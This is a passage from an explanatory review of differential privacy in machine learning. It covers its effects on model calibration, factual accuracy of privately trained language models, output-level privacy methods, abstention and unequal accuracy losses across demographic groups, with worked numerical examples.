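| WNLI (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 45.1% | 0.549 | 0.442 | 0.468 |

Recalibration helped in every case, but on HANS and WNLI the recalibrated private model was still wrong about half the time and far too confident. The model trained without privacy was also badly miscalibrated on both sets, so privacy accounts for only part of the error on unfamiliar data, and removing it would not make the confidence figures trustworthy. A hospital that buys a model recalibrated on another hospital's patients has the same problem and needs to check the confidence figures on its own patients.

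Groups within one hospital can also differ. In the table of identical patients, a temperature of 3.7 was right for those with a 70% chance of staying out but made the figures worse for those with a 90% chance. If most of the first kind were men and most of the second were women, the correction would improve the figures for men and worsen them for women. Overall ECE could still improve, and Zhang and colleagues did not report ECE by group. A developer can fit a separate correction for each group, but small groups have few records to fit it on. Conformal lists can also fail one group, because their guarantee is an average over all patients. If a minority makes up a tenth of patients, lists that contain the right answer for 95% of the majority and 45% of the minority still reach 90% overall.

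### Tests since 2025

The main experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used models that are small and old by current standards. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) compared eight private training methods, but only on MNIST's handwritten digits. With DP-SGD, ECE was 0.034 at ε = 0.5, 0.027 at ε = 2 and 0.023 at ε = 8, close to the 0.025 that Bu and colleagues found five years earlier at ε ≈ 2.3. The study's own method, which adjusts the clipping limit during training, had the lowest ECE at every ε, but it beat the next best method by less than the variation between repeated runs. The study reports that every private method was less well calibrated than ordinary training, but it doesn't give the ECE for ordinary training.

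Noise matters more when the budget is very small. *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data*, a 2025 study of asthma attacks in UK Biobank health records, measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The score worsened steadily once ε fell below about 0.25, and in a smaller matched sample it had already begun to worsen at ε = 1. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell patients apart, and at the smallest budgets that ability was close to random guessing, so the result doesn't show how much of the worsening came from calibration.

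As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a current large language model. Such models may also err differently when they write text. Private training had pushed the classifiers towards certainty, but Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning flattened a language model's next-word probabilities.

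## Whether private language models state more falsehoods

Flatter next-word probabilities make a language model more likely to pick an unusual word, which in a sentence about a drug or a date often makes the sentence false. Ramesh and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether private training makes models state more falsehoods. They tested a model they had privately fine-tuned and VaultGemma, which Google had pre-trained privately. In both cases, a smaller share of the private model's claims had support in a reference text.

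### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar articles

They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model whose pre-training text contains nothing from after 2020, on Wikipedia articles that appeared later. Of these, 124 were on AI, many about products that did not exist in 2020, and 231 were on science. They chose AI articles that mention one another, because a private model can hardly learn a fact that appears in only one record. Private training needs large batches, so they added 20,000 other Wikipedia articles, most of which were probably in GPT-J's pre-training text. The private runs used batches of 4,096 and the ordinary run used batches of 8, to suit each kind of training. The privacy guarantee covers a sequence of 512 tokens, though one passage in their appendix says it covers a whole document.

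In the test, each model generated a Wikipedia article several times from its title. Another language model split each text into single claims and checked them against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports. True claims that the real article leaves out also lower the score, so a low score doesn't always mean the model stated falsehoods.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
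|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (ε = ∞) | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |
| No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on older articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 | not given |

The model in the last row was trained to write Wikipedia articles without seeing any of the new ones, so its score reflects knowledge of the format but not the facts. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning on the new articles scored 7.4 points higher than this baseline, while private fine-tuning scored 3.5 points higher at ε = 16 and 1.3 points higher at ε = 8. On science topics, ordinary fine-tuning gained 3.5 points, and private fine-tuning gained 1.0 at ε = 16 and 0.9 at ε = 8. Private fine-tuning therefore produced between about a sixth and a half of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

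These differences are small compared with their margins of error. The 95% interval for the AI score runs from 33 to 42 for the ordinary model and from 27 to 36 at ε = 8. But in paired tests on the worst article for each topic, the private models were significantly worse except at ε = 16 on AI topics. All the models scored within about a point of each other on the older articles, which were probably part of GPT-J's pre-training text, so private fine-tuning did not damage what the model had already learned.

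A lower score could mean more unsupported claims or fewer supported ones. Ramesh and colleagues also report the average number of claims per generated article. Multiplying that average by the score gives roughly the number of supported claims, and the rest are unsupported.

| Model | AI: supported claims | AI: unsupported claims | Science: supported claims | Science: unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
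| Ordinary (ε = ∞) | 4.2 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

The number of unsupported claims hardly changed. The paper also counts groups of claims that make the same point. On AI topics, the ordinary model produced 1,992 unsupported groups and the private model produced 2,011 at ε = 8, while supported groups fell from 1,198 to 1,019. Someone reading the private model's article would meet about as many unsupported claims as before, with less correct information around them. Private models do generate incorrect content where they could have left a gap, as Ramesh and colleagues stress, but the ordinary model did so about as often.

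They also had five computer science graduate students check claims from 30 pairs of AI-written articles, comparing the ordinary model with the private one at ε = 16. Among articles with high automatic scores, the students' average rating for truth was 0.51 for the ordinary model and 0.43 for the private one. The gap was larger for support in the source article, at 0.54 and 0.32, so some of the private model's unsupported claims were true. Among low-scoring articles, the truth ratings were almost equal, at 0.18 and 0.17. The automatic checker agreed only moderately with the students on the ordinary model's text and less on the private model's, so its scores are a rough guide to small differences.

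The private models also repeated the same errors. Asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the ordinary model correctly described it as a model but wrongly claimed that it generates molecular structures. Both private models described a shooter video game, with details that recurred across attempts. Ramesh and colleagues take such repetition as a sign that privacy systematically shifts a model towards falsehoods. However, the private model's errors look like those of a model that never learned the subject, because ordinary fine-tuning on older articles produced almost the same balance of repeated supported and unsupported claims as private training at ε = 8. On AI topics, the private model made 0.34 repeated supported claims for every repeated unsupported one, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model trained on older articles and 0.49 for the ordinary model trained on the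 new ones.

After fine-tuning on older articles alone, however, the private models in an appendix table scored higher on the new AI topics than the ordinary model did (36.7 at ε = 16, against 32.7). This may mean that private training does less harm when the training data contains no new facts. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because two of the science averages in the same table are too high for the quartiles beside them.

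Ramesh and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss with a method that adds less noise to the parameters that matter most for the model's predictions. The method barely changed scores, and they found gaps in its privacy proof.

### Private pre-training

VaultGemma was trained entirely with differential privacy, at ε = 2. Ramesh and colleagues gave it the same article titles and compared it with four models trained without differential privacy. The table leaves out the first-generation Gemma 2B, which scored within about one percentage point of Gemma 2 2B on every set. The figures are again percentages of supported claims.

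| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Older Wikipedia | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored well below all three ordinary Gemma models on every set. On science, it did no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model whose training data left out Wikipedia, although VaultGemma's training data probably included the articles themselves. On AI topics, VaultGemma beat GPT-2 XL by more than 15 points, but GPT-2 XL is older than most of the products in those articles.

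How often each subject appears on the web may explain the difference. By the time Google trained VaultGemma, thousands of pages discussed ChatGPT, so the model could learn about it without depending on any one page. Few pages discuss follicular drug delivery. Ramesh and colleagues didn't count how often each topic occurred in the training data, so this explanation is a guess, though it fits Google's statement that VaultGemma generally learns facts found in many sequences.

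It is unclear how much of the gap between VaultGemma and the other Gemma models is due to privacy, because none of them matches VaultGemma in both size and training data. Ramesh and colleagues could not afford to pre-train two matching models, one with privacy and one without.

### Flatter probabilities and wrong words

To find out why private models state fewer facts correctly, Ramesh and colleagues measured how widely the fine-tuned models spread their next-token probabilities. One measure was nucleus size, the smallest number of tokens needed to reach 90% of the probability. The other was effective vocabulary size, e^H, where H is the entropy of the probabilities. This is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

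Suppose a model naming the drug that caused a rash gives the right name a probability of 90% and ten wrong names 1% each. Its nucleus size is 1 token and its effective vocabulary about 1.7. If private training lowers the right name to 50% and raises the wrong ones to 5% each, the nucleus grows to 9 tokens and the effective vocabulary to about 6.3. A model that picks words in proportion to these probabilities would name a wrong drug half the time instead of one time in ten. Private fine-tuning raised both measures in GPT-J, more at ε = 8 than at ε = 16.

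They also tested the idea on a toy model that learns only which word follows which. They trained it on 200 statements about which person ate which food and where, drawn from 2,000 true statements among 25,000 possible ones. The more privacy noise they added to the model's word counts, the larger the share of false statements it generated. Duplicating some of the true training statements, which made the model overconfident about them, lowered that share slightly. This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, in which the lower limit on hallucination falls as miscalibration rises. Privacy noise also miscalibrates the model, but it moves probability towards statements that were not in the training data.

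Flatter probabilities alone don't explain the result for GPT-J, however. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model favour its likeliest words, and the main results use a temperature of 0.3. At that setting, the model in the rash example that gave the right drug a 50% chance would name a wrong one only about once in 200 attempts. If flattening were the main cause, the gap between private and ordinary models should be much wider at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But on science articles, with a different checking model, the gap between ε = ∞ and ε = 8 was 3.1 points at a temperature of 0.3 and 2.8 points at 1.0.

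GPT-J's probabilities also became flatter on the older articles, where its factual score didn't fall. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the ranking of possible next words changes. If the right word is still the likeliest, a flatter distribution does little harm, but if a wrong word moves ahead of it, a low temperature makes the error more frequent. They compared the private model's nucleus with the ordinary model's at each position in the text. At ε = 16, the share of tokens common to both was 0.71 on older articles and 0.62 on the new ones. The lower overlap on new articles supports their suggestion, but the difference is modest, and overlap doesn't show whether the right word ranked first.

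Differences in training may explain why privacy flattens a language model's probabilities but makes classifiers overconfident. A classifier has a few possible answers and thousands of examples of each, so clipping can let the majority drive its confidence towards 100%. A language model learning a new fact has to raise the probability of one word above those of tens of thousands of others, and only a few training sequences teach it to do so. Clipping limits the effect of each sequence and noise obscures it, so the probability stays spread out. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by training both kinds of model side by side.

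A language model can also be both unsure and overconfident. If it gives its most likely word a probability of 30% and such words are right 20% of the time, it is overconfident by 10 points. Ramesh and colleagues measured how spread out GPT-J's probabilities were, but not how often its most likely word was right at each level of confidence, so their results don't show whether the fine-tuned model was calibrated. A reader couldn't have seen the extra uncertainty anyway, since the claim that AlphaEvolve is a first-person shooter contains no hint of doubt.

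### How often a fact must recur

Ramesh and colleagues then tested how many times a private model must see a fact to learn it. They invented facts about fictional places, such as "the capital of zephyria is mordath", so that no model could have learned them before. Five facts appeared once in each pass over the data, five appeared three times, and so on up to 60 times. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes, so the most frequent facts appeared 900 times in all. They counted the five facts at each frequency as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 50%.

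| Privacy budget | Repetitions per pass needed by pre-trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| ε = ∞ | 1 |
| ε = 1,311 | 7 or 30 |
| ε = 30 | 60 |
| ε = 13 | not learned at 60 |
| ε = 6 | not learned at 60 |

The text gives two thresholds for the pre-trained model at ε = 1,311, first 30 repetitions and later 7. The later sentence gives 30 as the threshold for a version of GPT-2 that started from random parameters. The appendix defines the threshold without repeating the number, but it states that pre-trained models learn at lower frequencies than randomly initialised ones. The figure of 7 is therefore more likely to be right, because a threshold of 30 for both models would mean there was no difference. The randomly initialised model learned nothing at any of the smaller privacy budgets.

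Ramesh and colleagues conclude that models fine-tuned on sensitive data with meaningful guarantees will probably not learn most facts. But their experiment makes learning unusually hard, with only 580 sentences per pass and batches of 64. If their GPT-2 is the standard version with 124 million parameters, the noise added to each batch's average gradient at ε = 6 is roughly 150 times that average's maximum possible length. In VaultGemma's training, the noise was only about 4% of the maximum. Larger batches and more data would lower the number of repetitions needed to learn a fact, and VaultGemma's lead over GPT-2 XL on AI topics suggests that a private model can learn recent facts at ε = 2. The experiment shows that a hospital with a few hundred records can't privately teach a model new facts this way, but it doesn't give a threshold that holds for larger datasets.

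### Privacy applied when the model answers

A developer can also leave the model's training unchanged and protect the documents it uses to answer. Many assistants look up records and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Private training doesn't protect these records because they were never in the training data.

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2026), in *DP-Fusion*, limit how much sensitive words in a document can affect each word of the output. In its simplest version, the method works like this:

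1. Software or a person marks the sensitive words, such as names and dates.
2. The model computes its next-word probabilities twice, once from the full document and once from a copy with the marked words blanked out.
3. The method mixes the two as λ × (full) + (1 − λ) × (blanked), with the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the mixture within a fixed distance of the blanked version.
4. It draws the next word from the mixture, then repeats the process.

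The distance is the Rényi divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For example, a hospital might use the method to paraphrase a letter saying that a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and treat the drug's name as sensitive. Given the full letter, the model has a 95% chance of writing "warfarin" next. When the name is blanked out, its most likely choice is "aspirin". The table shows the probabilities after mixing.

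| Limit on divergence | λ | Warfarin | Aspirin | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blanked letter) | 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 95% | 3% | 2% |

Under a strict privacy limit, the paraphrase names the wrong drug about three times out of four. The model could instead write "a medicine" when the probabilities for the drug names are spread out. In an example from Thareja and colleagues, a paraphrase of a court judgment replaced a trial's start date with "a certain date", which is vague but true.

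They tested the method with Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Limits from 0.01 to 0.10 gave ε between about 16 and 66. To check how much information survived, they had the model answer multiple-choice questions about short passages that a privacy method had rewritten. They also ran an attack that tried to pick the hidden words from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

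| Passage given to the model | Correct answers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the original | 98% | 63% |
| Paraphrase with sensitive words removed | 34% | 28% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 37% | 26% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 5 | 60% | 46% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 10 | 85% | 56% |

At the strict limit, DP-Fusion did about as well as removing the sensitive words. At limits of 5 and 10 it preserved much more information, but the attacks succeeded about twice as often. The formal guarantee was also meaningless at those limits, since the paper's formula gives an ε of about 2,000 for a 200-token text at a limit of 5. The model had to choose one of four options for each question, so a wrong answer could come from a gap in the passage or from a false statement in it. Adding the option "the passage doesn't say" would have separated the two.

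The method did better on clinical case reports, where more than half of the text counted as sensitive. At a limit of 10, its paraphrases were almost as similar to the originals as ordinary paraphrases (0.83 against 0.84, where 1 is identical), and attacks succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary paraphrases. Several of the attack rates on these reports were below the 20% expected from guessing, so the attack may have been a poor test there. The similarity score compares the general meaning of two texts, so it might hardly change if a paraphrase swapped warfarin for aspirin. The guarantee also covers only the words that someone has marked, so it doesn't protect a patient whom the letter identifies through an unmarked detail.

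Joo, Koh and Jung (2026), in *PEARL*, studied systems that retrieve documents and found that adding differential privacy to the model's output significantly increased hallucination. They attribute this to a conflict between what the retrieved document makes likely and what the model learned in training, which they measure with a score called the confidence gap. In the warfarin letter, the document supports one drug and the model's general knowledge supports another, and privacy weakens the document's influence.

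The confidence gap rose and fell with both hallucination and the exposure of personal details. *PEARL* therefore uses the gap to divide the privacy budget unevenly among words and sentences. It concentrates protection on passages with personal information, redacts sensitive content and rewrites sentences that look unreliable. Joo, Koh and Jung report that this reduced hallucination while preserving the privacy guarantee. If so, part of the rise in falsehoods comes from spreading the noise evenly over the text, and a developer can avoid that part without choosing a larger ε.

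### Reports that leave out unsupported claims

A system can also check each claim against the private data and publish only those that pass. Takahashi and Hiraoka (2026), in *PrivCert*, do this for reports about a collection of records, such as a summary of what patients complain about. Their system draws up candidate statements without looking at the records, then counts privately how many records support each one. It publishes a statement only if

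share of records that support it + noise − safety margin ≥ threshold

and otherwise leaves it out. The developer chooses the threshold, say 5% of records, and sets the margin so that any unsupported statement has at most a small chance β of getting through.

A statement has at least an even chance of publication only if the number of records supporting it exceeds the largest unsupported count by at least (1/ε) × ln(1/(2β)). For a single statement with β = 5% and ε = 1, that margin is 3 records. If 200 statements share a total privacy budget of 10, each gets ε = 0.05 and needs a margin of 47 records. This hardly matters in a collection of 100,000 records, but a clinic with 300 patients would have to leave out many true statements.

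Takahashi and Hiraoka tested the system on court cases, chatbot conversations, and restaurant and business reviews at ε = 10. Between 0% and 1.4% of the statements it published lacked enough support. When InvisibleInk, an existing method, wrote free text about the same data with word-by-word privacy, 62% to 99% of its claims lacked support. That figure doesn't show that privacy caused the unsupported claims, because they didn't test free text from a model that could read the data without privacy protection. Claims that are true of too few records also count as unsupported, so the figure is not a rate of falsehood.

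On the chatbot conversations, about 30% of the candidate statements had enough support. The system published about nine in ten of these with a privacy budget of ε = 20, but only about one in eight at ε = 1. At ε = 1, almost 30% of the published statements were unsupported, even though each unsupported candidate had only about a 2% chance of publication. This happened because there were more than twice as many unsupported candidates as supported ones, and the system published few of the supported ones. Limiting the error rate for each candidate therefore doesn't ensure that the report as a whole is trustworthy.

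### Training a model to say "I don't know"

PrivCert can decline because it counts records before it publishes anything. A privately trained model has no such count, so it would have to estimate its own uncertainty. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) studied this for classifiers that may decline to answer, in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*. They found that private training made the classifiers worse at choosing which cases to decline, as well as less accurate. Private models could match the accuracy of ordinary ones on the cases they answered, but only by answering considerably fewer cases as the privacy budget shrank.

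In a small experiment, classifiers were trained on 1,000 points from one class and a single distant point from another. The ordinary model classified the distant point correctly, but the private models at ε = 7, 3 and 1 all got it wrong. Their confidence in the wrong answer grew as ε fell, meaning as privacy became stronger. A rule that declines low-confidence cases would not catch that error. In a hospital, a patient with an unusual case could get a confident wrong answer when the model should have declined.

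A common way to detect doubtful cases is to train several models and decline to answer when they disagree, but the models share one privacy budget, so each needs more noise. The method that worked best under privacy saves copies of one model at different points in its training and declines when the earlier copies disagree with the final one. The copies come from a single private run, so comparing them uses no more of the privacy budget.

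Developers can reward ordinary language models for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning in which "I don't know" receives a higher reward than a wrong answer. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which other kinds of fine-tuning made models less able to abstain, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its records may make it less able to decline, whether or not the training is private.

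A model can also decline to describe something and still state falsehoods in the same answer. *PhantomBench* examined 64 responses in which models had correctly declined to describe something that does not exist, and found false information about related subjects in 11 of them. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", one model replied that no such incident was widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that the researchers marked as invented.

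Ramesh and colleagues did not train their models to express uncertainty or to refuse. They expect that such training would not remove the risk of hallucination but might reduce the drawbacks of privacy. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this on a privately trained language model. Nor does anyone appear to have tested whether such a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, as the MASK benchmark does for ordinary models.

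Such a test would not need a larger privacy budget. A developer could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same records, one with privacy and one without, and then use public questions to reward both for declining when unsure. The developer would have to count correct, wrong and declined answers separately, because a private model that declines more often can make fewer false statements while giving less help. GPT-J's probabilities became flatter even on articles where it was as accurate as before. If a private model's uncertainty is a less reliable sign that it doesn't know the answer, training it to decline when unsure could make it withhold facts it has learned correctly.

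## Whether minority groups lose more accuracy

Private models tend to learn only what recurs often in their training data, so groups with few records should lose the most accuracy when a developer adds privacy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this by training neural networks with and without DP-SGD on data in which one group was rare, and the rare group lost more accuracy. Later researchers confirmed that privacy often affects groups unequally, but the smallest group does not always lose the most, and the size of the gap depends heavily on how the developer trains the model.

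### Faces, tweets, animals and digits

| Task | Training examples | Rare group | Share of data | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a photo of a face | 30,000 | 500 darker-skinned faces | 1.7% | target below 10 |
| Positive or negative tweet | 61,000 | 1,000 tweets in African-American English | 1.6% | 3.87 and 8.99 |
| Type of plant or animal in a photo | 60,000 | 1,119 photos of ray-finned fish | 1.9% | 4.67 |
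| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 54,649 | 500 images of the digit 8 | 0.9% | 6.23 |

In all four tasks, private training lowered accuracy more for the rare group than for the common ones. In a further test on 60,000 faces, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov split people into 72 groups by age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups, and accuracy fell most for the groups on which the ordinary model was already weak.

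The face, tweet and animal results all have weaknesses. The 5,000 test faces had the same mix as the training faces, so only about 83 were darker-skinned, and a single photo moved that group's accuracy by 1.2 points. The tweet model learned too slowly under privacy, so the researchers marked 90% of the tweets with an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect. For African-American English, the test partly measured whether the model could learn a symbol that appeared in about 450 tweets of each sentiment. The animal model trained on batches of only 32 photos, which makes the noise large compared with the signal. Reptiles were fairly rare in that data, yet both the private and non-private models did well on them.

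The digit test is easier to interpret. Private training lowered accuracy on the eights from 97% to 77%, and on the twos from 99% to 98%. Either clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on the eights to 93%, so the 20-point loss from using both was far more than the sum of the separate losses. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used only noise, the eights' gradients were large enough to stand out from it. When they used only clipping, the small remaining gradients could still adjust parts of the model that other digits didn't affect. With both, the average gradient for the eights was still about 110 times the clipping limit at the end of training, so clipping removed 99% of it and noise obscured much of the rest.

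DP-SGD caused this loss, but differential privacy doesn't require it. The guarantee for one image is ε = 6.23. For 500 images together, the simplest accounting gives an ε of more than 3,000, which is too large to restrict anything.

They also trained a next-word model on posts from 80,000 Reddit users, limiting each user's total influence. The private model did worse than the ordinary one for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words and much better for people with very small vocabularies, because it usually predicted the most common words. Their settings imply a noise multiplier of only about 0.01, so the model had almost no formal privacy protection.

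### How clipping and noise reduce a group's influence

Suppose a hospital trains on batches of 1,000 patients, ten of whom belong to a minority group. The majority's gradients have length C, the clipping limit. The minority's are typically three times as long because the model fits those patients badly. Clipping leaves the majority's gradients unchanged and shortens the minority's to a third of their length. If all the gradients in each group point the same way, the minority's share of the combined pull falls from 30C out of 1,020C, or 2.9%, to 10C out of 1,000C, or 1%.

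The noise is the same for both groups. With σ = 1, its standard deviation in any direction is C, which is a tenth of the largest total gradient the minority can contribute (10C) but only about a thousandth of the majority's (990C).

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, turned these two effects into formulas. They measure the harm to a group by its excess loss, which is its average loss under private training minus its loss under the best non-private model. A method is fair in their sense if every group has the same excess loss. For one training step with learning rate η, they approximate the two parts of group a's excess loss as

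clipping part ≈ η × (g_a · g − g_a · ḡ) + ½η² × E[ḡ_B · H_a ḡ_B − g_B · H_a g_B]

noise part ≈ ½η² × v × Tr(H_a)

g_a is the group's average gradient, g is the average gradient over all the data, and ḡ is the same average taken after clipping. The subscript B marks these averages for one random batch, and E is the average over batches. The dot product g_a · g is large when the overall step greatly reduces the group's loss, so the first bracket measures how much of that reduction clipping removes. H_a describes how sharply the group's loss curves around the current parameters, Tr(H_a) adds up that curvature over all parameters, and v is the variance of the noise on each parameter.

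With η = 0.1 and v = 0.01, noise raises a group's loss by 0.05 per step if its curvature adds up to 1,000, and by 0.01 if it adds up to 200. Group size isn't in the noise formula and matters only indirectly, because a model usually fits small groups worse.

Tran and colleagues also analysed a simpler method, which adds noise to a finished model instead of to each training step. With this method, if the model is linear and minimises squared error, the harm to a group depends only on how large the numbers in its records are. A hospital could equalise the harm by rescaling each group's numbers separately, but it would need to know each patient's group when making a prediction.

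### Wrong direction or short steps

Clipping changes both the length and the direction of a training step. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that the change of direction causes most of the harm. A higher learning rate can make up for short steps, but steps in the wrong direction lead to a worse model, and the error builds up over training.

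The invented batch of four patients, where clipping alone reversed one parameter's movement, shows the difference. The table gives the approximate fall in each patient's loss after one step at a learning rate of 0.01. In the last column, the clipped step has the same length as the ordinary step, so the two steps differ only in direction.

| Patient | Gradient length | Ordinary step | Clipped step | Clipped step at the ordinary length |
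|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.105 | 0.024 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.015 | −0.002 | −0.015 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.282 | 0.029 | 0.182 |

Clipping shrinks almost all the gains, and a higher learning rate makes up for that. Patients 1 and 2 then gain about 40% more than without clipping, while patient 4, about whom the model was most wrong, gains a third less. If patient 4 represents a minority, anyone who looks only at the majority will miss this harm because of the higher learning rate.

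Esipova and colleagues tested the two errors separately on a set of digits with few eights, without adding noise. The model got 93.5% of the eights right when only the length of the steps was wrong, and 84.1% when only the direction was wrong. With the direction error, accuracy on twos also fell from 99.0% to 96.8%. They also derived a condition that predicts which group clipping will harm more. On census data, it closely tracked the real gap between men and women, while a condition from Tran and colleagues predicted no gap.

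Each formula describes a single step. Esipova and colleagues point out that adding up the terms over a whole run does not explain the final gap, because each step starts from a different model.

### When the larger group loses more

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the digit experiment and found a larger gap. Accuracy fell 7 points on twos and 68 points on eights, to about 25%. They then trained models to predict income from two census datasets, Adult (United States) and Dutch, at ε between 2.7 and 4.0.

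| Data | Men | Women | Accuracy lost, men | Accuracy lost, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Adult, equal numbers | 14,000 | 14,000 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 | 24.0 |

Women make up a third of the original Adult data, but men lost more accuracy under private training. Men also lost more in the original Dutch data, where the groups were almost equal in size and the ordinary model was more accurate for men. When Xu and colleagues removed two-thirds of the Dutch women, women lost more, and the private model was right for only 47% of them on a yes-or-no question. In general, the group with the longer gradients under private training lost more. Gradient length depends partly on the group's size and partly on how hard the group is to predict.

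The Adult result may have a simpler explanation. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in that data earn more than $50,000, so a model that answered "no" for everybody would be right for about 69% of men and 89% of women. The private model was right for 68.7% of men and 88.4% of women. Privacy apparently made it give everyone the more common answer, and men lost more accuracy because that answer is wrong for more of them.

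Mangold and colleagues proved in 2023 that privacy can change common measures of group fairness only by a bounded amount, and that this bound shrinks as the number of training records grows. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues note in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) that the bound also shrinks when the model's margins are larger, meaning that people's scores lie further from the cut-off between two answers.

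Suppose noise moves each patient's score by at most 0.2. Then only patients within 0.2 of the cut-off can get a different prediction. If they make up 3% of women and 1% of men, privacy can lower accuracy by at most 3 points for women and 1 point for men. With ten times as many records and the same ε and number of steps, the noise is ten times smaller, so far fewer patients are close enough to the cut-off for their predictions to change. But this reasoning holds only if the private model approaches the ordinary one as the data grows. Aggressive clipping can prevent that, as the proof about logistic regression showed, so a hospital can't rely on more data alone.

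### How much depends on the training settings

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that accuracy on the eights, the rare group, fell by 20 points, while Xu and colleagues found a drop of 68. Both teams trained a network of 431,000 parameters with the same noise multiplier, clipping limit, batch size and number of passes over nearly identical data. Their learning rates were 0.05 and 0.01 respectively, which probably explains much of the gap. A low learning rate leaves a private model undertrained, and the rare group loses the most accuracy because the model learns it slowest.

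Xu and colleagues also varied the clipping limit C while keeping ε at 6.55. The table shows the accuracy lost, in points, compared with ordinary training.

| Method | All digits | Twos | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| DP-SGD, C = 2 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| DP-SGD, C = 3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| DP-SGD, C = 4 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 13.8 |
| DP-SGD, C = 5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
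| Group-specific clipping | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Raising the limit C from 1 to 5 removed more than four-fifths of the accuracy loss on the eights without weakening the privacy guarantee. The loss was still falling at C = 5, so a higher limit might have reduced it further. Most of the 68-point loss therefore came from a poor choice of C, but even at C = 5 the eights lost over seven times as much accuracy as the twos.

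In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues argued that the unequal harm mostly disappears when developers choose settings for the private model instead of copying them from the ordinary one. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim at ε = 5 on six datasets of people and images. With settings copied from ordinary training, the gap in accuracy between groups grew significantly on four of them. Choosing settings for the private model raised overall accuracy on all six and narrowed the accuracy gap on three, but it removed the harm completely on only one, a dataset for predicting rearrest. It didn't narrow the accuracy gap on either of the two image datasets.

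The result also depended on the measure. On bar exam data, private training widened the gap in one measure of how well the model ranks people by risk, but not the gap in accuracy. On Adult, it widened the accuracy gap but not the gaps in ranking. A hospital that checks only one measure can therefore miss harm that shows up in another.

Still, Demelius and colleagues found that private models with similar accuracy usually had similar gaps, and that more accurate ones tended to have smaller gaps. A developer who tunes for accuracy will therefore often help the worse-off group, even without knowing who belongs to it. Demelius and colleagues tried up to 384 combinations of settings on private data without counting this toward the privacy budget, so the real guarantee is weaker than ε = 5.

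### Clipping each group differently

The group-specific method in the table gives each group its own limit. At each step, it works like this:

1. Count, for each group, how many gradients in the batch exceed a base limit C₀, and add noise to the counts.
2. Set the group's limit to C₀ × (1 + the share of its gradients above C₀ ÷ the share for the whole batch).
3. Clip each gradient to its group's limit, then add noise scaled to the highest limit.

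If every gradient from a minority exceeds C₀, and half of all gradients across groups do, the minority's limit is C₀ × (1 + 1 ÷ 0.5), or three times C₀. Patients in groups with lower limits have less influence, but the same noise protects them, so their privacy is stronger than the stated ε guarantees.

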